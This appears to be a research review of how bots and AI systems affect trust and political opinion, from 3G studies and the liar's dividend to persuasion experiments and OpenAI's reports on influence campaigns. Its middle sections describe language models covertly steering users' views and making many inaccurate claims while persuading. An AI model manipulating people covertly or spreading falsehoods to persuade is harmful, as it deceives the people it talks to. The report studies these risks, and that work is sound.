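Bots could reduce trust in governments, the news or elections through what they post, for example by repeating false claims of electoral fraud. They could also reduce trust if people hear that bots are everywhere and begin to doubt what they read. The American surveys on Russian trolls measured political positions and votes, not trust in elections or the news. The closest large study of how online content affects trust examines the arrival of mobile internet, which is a much broader change than bots.

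### Mobile internet and confidence in governments

3G was the first mobile network that let people browse the web and watch videos freely on their phones, and it reached some regions years before others. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020) combined coverage maps with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. They used difference-in-differences to compare regions where coverage grew at different speeds.

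In the average region, the share of people with 3G coverage rose by 39 percentage points over the decade. The researchers estimate that this lowered the share of people who had confidence in the national government by 2.5 points, from an average of 51 percent. It also raised the share who thought government corruption was widespread by 1.4 points, from 77 percent. Results for confidence in the courts and in the honesty of elections were similar.

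Several checks suggest that 3G caused the change. Approval of the government was not already falling in these regions before coverage rose sharply. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any web pages, did not have this effect. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not fall. The estimates shrank when the researchers compared only regions of the same country in the same year, so 2.5 points may be too high.

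The study measures internet access, not exposure to bots, and much of the effect probably came from accurate information. Approval fell only where governments did not censor the internet, and it fell further where they controlled the traditional media. Real corruption scandals had more effect on public opinion in regions with 3G, and the least corrupt governments became more popular as coverage spread. Guriev and colleagues had no data to test whether false stories also contributed, though they describe those that spread on WhatsApp during Jair Bolsonaro's 2018 presidential campaign in Brazil.

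Many bot campaigns should have raised confidence in the government if they had worked. The Venezuelan government's accounts and the Peñabots in Mexico, for example, promoted their countries' presidents. An average across 116 countries could hide successful propaganda in some of them and successful smears in others.

National polls on trust would not isolate the effect of bots in Mexico, Venezuela or the Philippines either, because other events moved opinion at the same time. Guriev and colleagues estimate that a 2.2-point rise in the unemployment rate lowers government approval as much as a decade of 3G expansion did. Venezuela's campaign ran during an economic collapse that would have destroyed confidence in almost any government.

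### Believing that bots are everywhere

People tend to think bots are very common, and looking at some strengthens that belief. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, asked 964 Americans to label each of 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bots, as a bot or a human. Participants answered the same questions before and after the task, and nobody told them which profiles they had labelled correctly.

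| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of social media accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| Bots' influence on oneself (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Bots' influence on the average user (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Confidence in recognising bots (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Wants the strictest change in the rules on bots | 27.1% | 38.6% |

Even the first estimate, 31.9 percent, is well above the figures for Twitter that the researchers cite. Twitter reported about 5 percent false or spam accounts, an academic study found 9 to 15 percent automated accounts, and Elon Musk said 20 percent. But participants estimated the share on social media generally, and people use "bot" for everything from spam to fake profiles, so some of the gap could come from different definitions.

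The participants also thought that bots influenced other people much more than themselves. They can't all be right, since each of them is one of the "other people" the rest had in mind. The study cannot show which estimate was wrong. The participants probably exaggerated the effect on others, since there is evidence that most campaigns persuade few people, but they may also have underestimated the effect on themselves.

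The changes after the task are harder to interpret. There was no control group, so answering the same questions twice could have changed some answers. Half of the profiles in the task were bots, far more than on any real platform, so participants may reasonably have raised their estimates. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may be temporary. They did not ask about trust in the news, the government or elections, so their study shows that thinking about bots makes people more worried and more supportive of regulation, but not that it makes them less trusting.

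Much of the public alarm about false information seems to come from worry that other people are gullible, according to surveys in Britain and the United States reported in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2023). Party loyalty also affects whom people suspect. In *Not our kind of crowd!*, it distorted American Twitter users' ideas of political bots and their ability to recognise them. Someone who believes that the other side consists largely of bots and dupes has little reason to listen to it. A bot campaign could therefore damage trust between citizens even if nobody believed its posts.

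*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that did measure trust. In early 2025, 17,199 of the newspaper's readers, nearly all of them subscribers, each received one of two picture quizzes. One asked them to identify AI-generated images, and the other asked where real photographs had been taken. Readers got 28 percent of the answers right on the first quiz and 88 percent on the second.

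Readers who had taken the AI quiz were more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. They trusted every news source in the survey less, including the newspaper itself, but only by about 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations. Yet their daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5 percent over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. The researchers explain that a reliable source becomes more valuable when people find other sources harder to judge, even if they trust that source a little less.

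The concern did not seem to last. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different and much smaller sample, found no effect on concern or trust. Its estimate for concern was precise enough to rule out a remaining effect a third as large as the original. It could not have detected a fall in trust as small as the first one, partly because almost all respondents gave the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* the highest possible rating. Subscribers to a respected newspaper also don't represent people who get their news from Facebook or TikTok, who may have no source they trust.

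News about misinformation can similarly move trust from one source to another. In two experiments reported in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, reading such coverage, most of which blamed social media for the problem, made people trust news on social media less and print news more. If trust mainly moves from less reliable sources to more reliable ones, lower trust in some sources does not harm society. Turkish users who learned that operators had faked about half of the top trends would be right to stop trusting the trending list.

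But people may become warier without getting better at recognising false stories. For *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), Song, Suau and colleagues asked about 1,600 people in Spain and Britain in June 2023 how much they trusted several false news items. Respondents generally trusted the items written by AI as much as those written by people.

### Dismissing true stories as fake

Once people know that fakes exist, a politician can falsely dismiss real evidence as fake. Legal scholars have called the benefit of doing this the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for it in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about one of four former politicians, two from each party, who had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a made-up reply in which the politician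 falsely called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

When the story was in text, the false claims raised support for the politician compared with no reply, by 0.17 standard deviations for the version about uncertainty and 0.21 for the version about opponents. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a false claim. Both versions raised support among the politician's own party, independents and supporters of the other party.

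The claims mostly failed when participants had watched a video of the politician. The exception was the version about opponents, which had no significant effect in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, fell from 22 to 8 percent. Growing awareness could have made the excuse more believable, but the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was strong.

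It is less clear that the excuse works because people are worried about misinformation. A denial that didn't mention fake news did almost as well, and the gap of 0.06 standard deviations could be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues also did not vary how much participants had heard about fakes, so they could not test whether publicity about bots or deepfakes makes lying more effective. In a further experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain.

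The false claims did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but this is probably because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. A single exposure may also have little effect on people who already distrust the media, and only 23 to 33 percent of those who saw no reply said they trusted it. In another experiment, *Populist attitudes and politicians' disinformation accusations* (2022), a politician's accusation lowered trust in the accused news outlet. It lowered trust in the media as a whole only among people with strong populist attitudes.

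A politician who dismisses a real recording as fake may not be believed, as a case from Sudan shows. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol said that a recording of him was an AI fake, but investigations found that it was authentic. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), his claim deceived fewer people than an actual deepfake from the same country did. One commenter replied that Ardol was too unimportant for anyone to fake his voice. A single case can't show how often such claims succeed, and the comments come only from people who chose to reply.

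### Whether warnings do harm

If suspicion does harm, people who warn about manipulation may be adding to it. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) tested this with 1,790 Americans in May 2022. Some read an article that stressed the dangers of disinformation, and others read one that cited the same studies but added evidence that disinformation has limited reach and effects. A control group read nothing. All participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

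The alarming article raised perceived threat by 0.17 points, and the balanced one lowered it by 0.81. The alarming article also reduced satisfaction with American democracy and raised support for restricting online speech, each by 0.19 points. The balanced article had neither effect. Neither article changed people's willingness to accept election results or their support for democracy as a system.

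These harms are small, and the evidence for them is weak. Both intervals nearly reach zero, and neither result would survive a standard correction for testing six such outcomes. Preliminary results from a similar experiment showed no effect of alarming wording on satisfaction with democracy. The balanced article also reduced fear without making people more satisfied. If fear of disinformation caused the dissatisfaction, a fall in fear nearly five times as large as the rise should have had some effect. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may demand protection when frightened but not give it up when reassured.

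Some researchers expect the effects of suspicion to build up as people hear warnings year after year. They cite an American study that interviewed the same people repeatedly and found that those who thought they had seen more misinformation were later more cynical about politics. This evidence is suggestive at best, because cynical people may also be quicker to label what they read as misinformation.

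Alarm about bots carries risks besides its effect on trust. People who think voters were tricked have an excuse to reject an election result. Support for strict rules on bots could help a government that wants to silence its critics, who may be accused of being bots. Exaggerated warnings also advertise the firms that sell these campaigns, such as Carlos Merlo's in Mexico.

The main reply is that silence would protect the people who run the campaigns. Newsrooms that don't know how operators fake trends may keep reporting fake trends as public opinion, as happened in Turkey. Exposure can also hurt politicians who use such methods. In a German survey experiment, people who saw evidence of links between two populist parties and Russian disinformation channels came to like both parties less. The case for silence is weakest where governments run the campaigns, because nobody else in power has much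 reason to reveal them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say their argument does not extend to countries with weak media institutions, such as the Philippines.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also support warning people about campaigns. They want the warnings to include how many people a campaign reached and how little is known about its effects. Jacob Shapiro sees little evidence that covert campaigns have major effects, but he still called for multilingual audits in the lecture summarised by CREST.

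Specific information may also work better than general warnings. In an experiment with 2,000 Americans reported by Scientific American, 19.5 percent of the control group's answers endorsed false claims about elections. The share was 10.6 percent among people who read a plain explanation of how officials protect elections, and 12.3 percent among those who also read a warning about conspiracy theories. Adding the warning evidently didn't help, though the difference between the last two figures is small.

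Results like these may not carry over to real life. During the 2024 presidential election, researchers tested a real information campaign among conservative voters in Texas. Similar messages had worked well in surveys, but the campaign did not raise general confidence in elections or reduce beliefs about illegal voting by non-citizens, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. An alarming article may likewise do less damage when people read it between other posts than when they read it for a survey and answer questions about it straight away.

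## Experiments with AI persuasion

The bots in the earlier campaigns could repeat a slogan but not argue with anyone who replied. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue about almost any political issue. Researchers have run randomised experiments with tens of thousands of people to test how many of them the models persuade.

A typical experiment starts by asking participants how much they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some of them to discuss it with a model told to argue for one side. Others read a message the model wrote, or join a comparison group that talks about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, and some researchers ask again weeks later. If the average rating afterwards is 59 among people who talked to the model and 50 in the comparison group, the effect is 9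 points.

An effect of 9 points on this scale may come from many people moving slightly, for example from 30 to 39, and still disagreeing with the statement. It does not mean that 9 in every 100 people changed sides.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). It recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 and tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Participants had to reply only twice to be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

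The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers by about 7 points, 3.6 points less than a conversation with the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger sample makes their result more credible. Most bot posts resemble the written message, except that they are shorter and people are not paid to read them.

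The researchers also compared ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive draft, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
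| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers trained another model on 56,283 conversations to predict which draft reply would shift opinion most, and used it to pick the reply. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. The operator of a bot network could therefore build a persuasive model without a commercial company's permission or safeguards. Using personal information to tailor messages helped little, though many warnings about AI propaganda focus on such tailoring.

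Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim, but many of the claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining all the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30 percent of them inaccurate.

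The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Correcting errors might therefore make such a model more accurate without making it much less persuasive.

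Telling a model to use facts may not always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven newer models the same instruction to use facts, in experiments on immigration and the minimum wage with 19,145 people. The instruction made no difference overall. It made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok slightly more persuasive, but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from about 20 percentage points to 11. Hackenburg and colleagues covered far more issues, so their result is the better guide to the models they tested, but it may not hold for later ones.

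### Candidates and elections

Opinions of well-known candidates are harder to change. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe a study that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* that year. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland also moved voters towards candidates they had liked less.

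The American effect is much smaller than Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4 points, but larger than that of a typical advertisement. The advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested in 2016 moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbots in the American study had about twice that effect, though the two studies used different participants and questions.

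Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about a candidate's personality, and the models had more influence on opponents than on supporters. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinion by more than 10 points. Campaign contact likewise has more effect in ballot measure votes than in general elections.

### Chatbots against real advertisements

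*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with campaign material in the same survey. The topic was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some of the 5,198 participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described students who could not afford college. Each raised support for the lower fees by about 13 percentage points.

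In another experiment, 5,267 people either talked to a newer Claude model or watched a real 30- to 60-second advertisement. The experiment covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisements, and was slightly less persuasive on a five-point scale.

The 2026 study by Chen, Kalla and Le reached a different result. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20 points and a campaign video by about 14. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by about 14 points and an advertisement by an estimated 6. The researchers estimated the advertisement's effect from their earlier experiment because a technical fault had shown participants a blank page instead. That experiment had found an effect of almost 10 points in a slightly different group of people.

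The researchers attribute the chatbots' lead to rapid progress in AI. But the chatbots also wrote much more, a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 in the 2025 experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not clearly outperform Claude Sonnet 4, tested three months earlier, although in the later experiment the chatbots argued for both sides. Longer conversations could therefore explain much of the improvement. They also take more of voters' time than an advertisement, which can last less than a minute.

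*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models can now also beat skilled people at written debate. It compared models with crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. But few political campaigns could hire champion debaters to talk to voters one at a time, so a model's low cost and ability to hold thousands of conversations at once may matter more than its skill.

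### Why effects may be smaller outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments are paid to follow the conversation closely, and they answer questions minutes after it ends, before they hear opposing arguments. Some may also guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers. A comparison group cannot correct for this because its members have not seen an argument that would suggest which answer the researchers want. The problem is smaller in a survey a month later, when participants may not remember which side the chatbot took.

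Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how well the survey results would carry over to real YouTube advertisements. The median answer was that the effect would be about 14 percent as large as in the survey. Answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, which suggests that even specialists know little about this.

Persuasion may also change people's opinions without changing what they do, or the reverse. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which models tried to change participants' views or get them to act, such as by donating to charity or signing a real petition. The models raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but their effects on attitudes did not predict their effects on behaviour. Signing a petition during a survey takes a few seconds, so this result is weak evidence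 of how people would vote weeks later.

Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). A covert campaign could have an advantage, because *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose makes it less persuasive. In conversations about economics, people were also less persuaded by a model they thought was politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. But in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. A bot may therefore gain more by concealing its motive than by pretending to be a person.

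### How many people would choose the conversation

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people would talk to a political chatbot outside a survey. They placed advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, fewer than one in 100. They calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 extra supporters, or roughly 4 for every 10,000 people reached. The estimate assumes that volunteers from Facebook are as easy to persuade as survey participants, who engaged more with the chatbot.

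The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertising. This comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that advertisements keep only 1 percent of their survey effect in real life, while chatbots keep all of theirs. If advertisements kept 14 percent, the experts' median estimate, they would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbot.

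People who already use a chatbot start conversations without being prompted by an advertisement, but few of their conversations concern elections. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite Anthropic's analysis of how Americans used Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Nearly 6 percent of conversations concerned politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for advice on how to vote.

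### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues ran the best test so far of AI persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot, with web search and a phone version, and emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The experiment included 3,160 people who had used the chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid them $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

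For 1,422 of the participants, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. When a conversation turned to jobs, money or taxes, the chatbot could add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. The other participants used the same chatbot without this instruction. At the end, 632 of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

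Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 on a five-point scale, almost exactly as much as one campaign advertisement did in 2016. A single open argument moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. Covert persuasion changed support for a proposed payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the open argument changed it by 21 points.

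Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of its conversations with these participants, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that could come up naturally in many conversations. After five weeks, only a third of participants had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 percent of the group still never saw basic income mentioned.

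The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation. The average participant had just over two such conversations, so they read perhaps 120 words about basic income over eight weeks. The open argument contained a median of 212 words on the subject in one sitting.

But frequency does not explain the whole gap. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict how many openings each participant would give the chatbot. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Even among people who encountered the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument that answers the person's objections.

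Timing exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers measured the open argument's effect immediately, while the effects of most covert remarks had already had days or weeks to fade. If the open argument's effect faded as fast as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, four times the covert campaign's effect.

The weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time. This is only weak evidence against the idea that small effects add up, because most people encountered no arguments in the first five weeks. The experiment also covered only eight weeks and one topic.

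The experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would normally be, because the researchers paid people to use the chatbot, added features that led to economic topics and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. But it also made persuasion harder, because the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained and participants had consented to a study that might show them persuasive material. A less subtle company could raise a topic more often, but users might notice. Even with the restrained version, participants were slightly more likely than the comparison group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

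These remarks are more comparable to social media bot posts than a nine-minute debate is, because most people see bot posts briefly while looking for something else. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot has a user's attention and some of their trust, while a bot network can show someone the same message many times from many accounts.

### How much of the effect lasts

Velez and colleagues had planned to survey participants again four weeks after the experiment, but cancelled the follow-up because the covert effect was so small. They did measure whether opinion changes lasted in a test before the main experiment, in which participants discussed social media with the chatbot. It either presented social media favourably or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

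Other experiments with follow-up surveys found similar retention:

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, candidates | 1 month | About one third |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), chatbot | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), teacher's video | 5 weeks | 56% |

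These figures are much higher than those for the television advertisements and mail in Kalla and Broockman's collection, where the best estimate was that none of the effect lasted.

The lasting effect does not seem to be unique to AI, since the teacher's video had one that lasted just as well. In both cases, people followed one argument closely for several minutes, and bots rarely get that much attention. Participants were paid to watch or talk, so they may also have remembered the material better than they would have at home.

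Retention also depends on the question. The 57 percent in the table comes from an average of three questions on immigration. On the question about college fees alone, both the chatbot and the video raised support by about 13 points at first, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later, less than 40 percent.

None of these experiments followed people for longer than five weeks. Each included only one follow-up measurement, which cannot show whether the remaining effect would have lasted for years or disappeared by the next month. Participants also heard the argument only once, so the experiments did not measure what would remain after a campaign that repeatedly targeted the same people.

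### Several accounts posing as a crowd

Nearly all of these experiments test direct persuasion. Bot campaigns depend more on making a view look popular, and much less research has examined how AI could help with that.

Campaigns have long posted the same text from many accounts, which is easy to spot. A language model can reword the message for each account so that it looks as if many people had the same thought independently. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* reports an experiment that compared the two methods. Participants who saw reworded posts thought more people agreed with a false claim than the comparison group did. Copied posts had no statistically significant effect.

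The estimated effect of the copied posts was about 70 percent as large as that of the reworded posts, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so this does not prove that rewording works better. Rewording may have a clearer advantage in making a campaign harder to find. For example, Gorodnichenko and colleagues flagged accounts that repeated the same text at least three times, a test that would miss reworded posts.

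*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) put people in group chats with three AI agents. In some chats all three opposed the participant, in others only one did, and in others the agents gradually changed sides. This is closer to a false majority than a conversation with one chatbot. But extra opponents can also bring extra arguments, which makes it hard to separate the effect of being outnumbered from the effect of the arguments. The participants also knew that they were talking to AI agents, whereas bots on social media pretend to be independent citizens.

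The other two routes, agenda-setting and illusory truth, have had even less attention. The covert chatbot raised a subject its users had not mentioned, which is close to agenda-setting, but Velez and colleagues' main results concern support for basic income, not how important people thought it was. Their experiment also repeated the subject, but the average participant saw only two or three mentions. To measure illusory truth, researchers would need to show people the same claim many times without argument and then ask whether it was true.

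## Reports on AI in real influence campaigns

Most public evidence on how covert campaigns use language models comes from OpenAI, which bans ChatGPT accounts that it links to influence operations and publishes case studies of the operations. Its investigators can see what an operator asked the model to write, and they search for the text online to check how many people liked, shared or replied to it. They don't survey readers, so the case studies can show how far a campaign spread but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

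OpenAI grades most operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and ranks how far content travels beyond the operation's own accounts. Category 1 content stays on one platform and nobody else picks it up. Category 2 content appears on several platforms with little pickup, and Category 3 requires some sign of a real audience. Coverage in real news outlets or a response from a public figure earns a higher rating. None of the five operations OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said at the time that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem of getting posts in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

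Several later operations have scored higher:

| Operation and origin | Reported | What the operators used AI for | Audience found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Five, Philippines | June 2025 | Short comments on TikTok and Facebook | Single-digit reactions at most | 2 |
| Data Center Bandwagon, China | June 2026 | Comments and images on X | None beyond its own activity | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | August 2026 | Posts and replies on five platforms | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
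| Bogus Bylines, Iran (comments) | October 2026 | Comments in English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines, Iran (articles) | October 2026 | Articles and pitches to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark, Russia | October 2026 | Mostly reports to superiors | Press coverage and a politician's response | 5 |

### Posts that few people noticed

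In the Chinese operation listed in the table, fake accounts posed as ordinary Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes the comments, comic strips and edited images they posted with links to genuine news stories. The operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments in China as clients. OpenAI concluded in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) that the campaign did not appear to have shifted public opinion. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* reports the campaign's Category 1 rating and cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans opposed having a data centre nearby than a nuclear power plant. Because opposition was already so widespread, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the fake accounts even with a good survey.

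A Russian operation that used AI video drew about 255,000 views on YouTube but showed little sign of influence. OpenAI found that the operation's main X account, Newstop Africa, had 172 followers in August 2025 and that none of its posts had more than four retweets. The YouTube channel, which featured an AI newsreader, averaged 5,100 views across 50 videos. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that news outlets had cited them. Someone who looked only at X would have concluded that the operation had almost no audience, but some of the YouTube views could have come from bots or from people who left after a few seconds.

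### Stories planted in real outlets

The operations with the widest reach placed their material in news outlets. In an operation called Bogus Bylines, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 and that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

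The total includes some placements that were easy to get. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one venue was the community section of Daily Kos, an American progressive site, where anyone can post without staff review. But the British-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which would have been much harder a few years earlier.

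Almost 100 articles in 15 months, or six or seven a month, is a small number for an attempt to change what people talk about. The American experiment by King, Schneer and White added about three articles in one week, when there was little competing news. An extra opinion piece about a war already in the headlines probably adds less discussion than one of those articles did.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covers Dark Clark, a Russian campaign against Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a forged email in May 2026 that appeared to come from the education authorities in Lima. The email told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian newspaper reported that one such event took place.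 A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

This was the first operation that OpenAI had placed in Category 5, but AI played a small part in it. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Some of those reports claimed successes that were not the operators' doing, so they are poor evidence of impact. The operators also generated some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and a few of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. The Category 5 rating depends on a single politician's reaction. Many Poles resented Bandera long before the forged email, so Klapper would probably have called its effect reinforcement.

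Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and that OpenAI finds those that get content into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This fits the Turkish evidence, where fake trends mattered most when newsrooms reported them. OpenAI's finding doesn't prove that planting stories works better, because better-funded operations may be more likely to try it and also better at everything else.

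Fake institutions can also support later campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site, but few people saw them. The operation's Telegram channels had more followers, though OpenAI did not establish how many were real.

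### The Philippines in 2025

Two Philippine cases drew attention in the months around the May 2025 midterm elections. President Marcos and the Duterte family, allies in 2022, had fallen out, and fake accounts supported both sides.

OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes the pro-Marcos case and links it to Comm&Sense Inc., a Philippine marketing company. The company had not replied to a request for comment when Inquirer's *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive* appeared. The operators gave ChatGPT social media posts about political events and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then had it write comments in bulk for each theme, usually of ten words or fewer, in English and Taglish (a mixture of Tagalog and English). The comments praised Marcos or criticised Vice President Sara Duterte. The operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistics about the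 campaign, probably to show clients.

Five TikTok channels posted the same pro-Marcos videos with different captions, and dozens of accounts added the comments underneath. On Facebook, the comments appeared under reports by mainstream news organisations. OpenAI found thousands of comments in all. None of those it examined had ten or more likes, shares or replies, and most had none.

Likes on individual comments are a poor measure of this campaign, because the operators wanted to flood the comment sections of news stories. A reader could scroll past 30 friendly comments and conclude that Marcos was popular without clicking on any of them. In van Dalen's Danish experiment, users became more willing to comment when they saw comments from people who agreed with them. OpenAI judged that the flooding was at best partly successful, but nobody measured how popular readers of those stories thought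 Marcos was.

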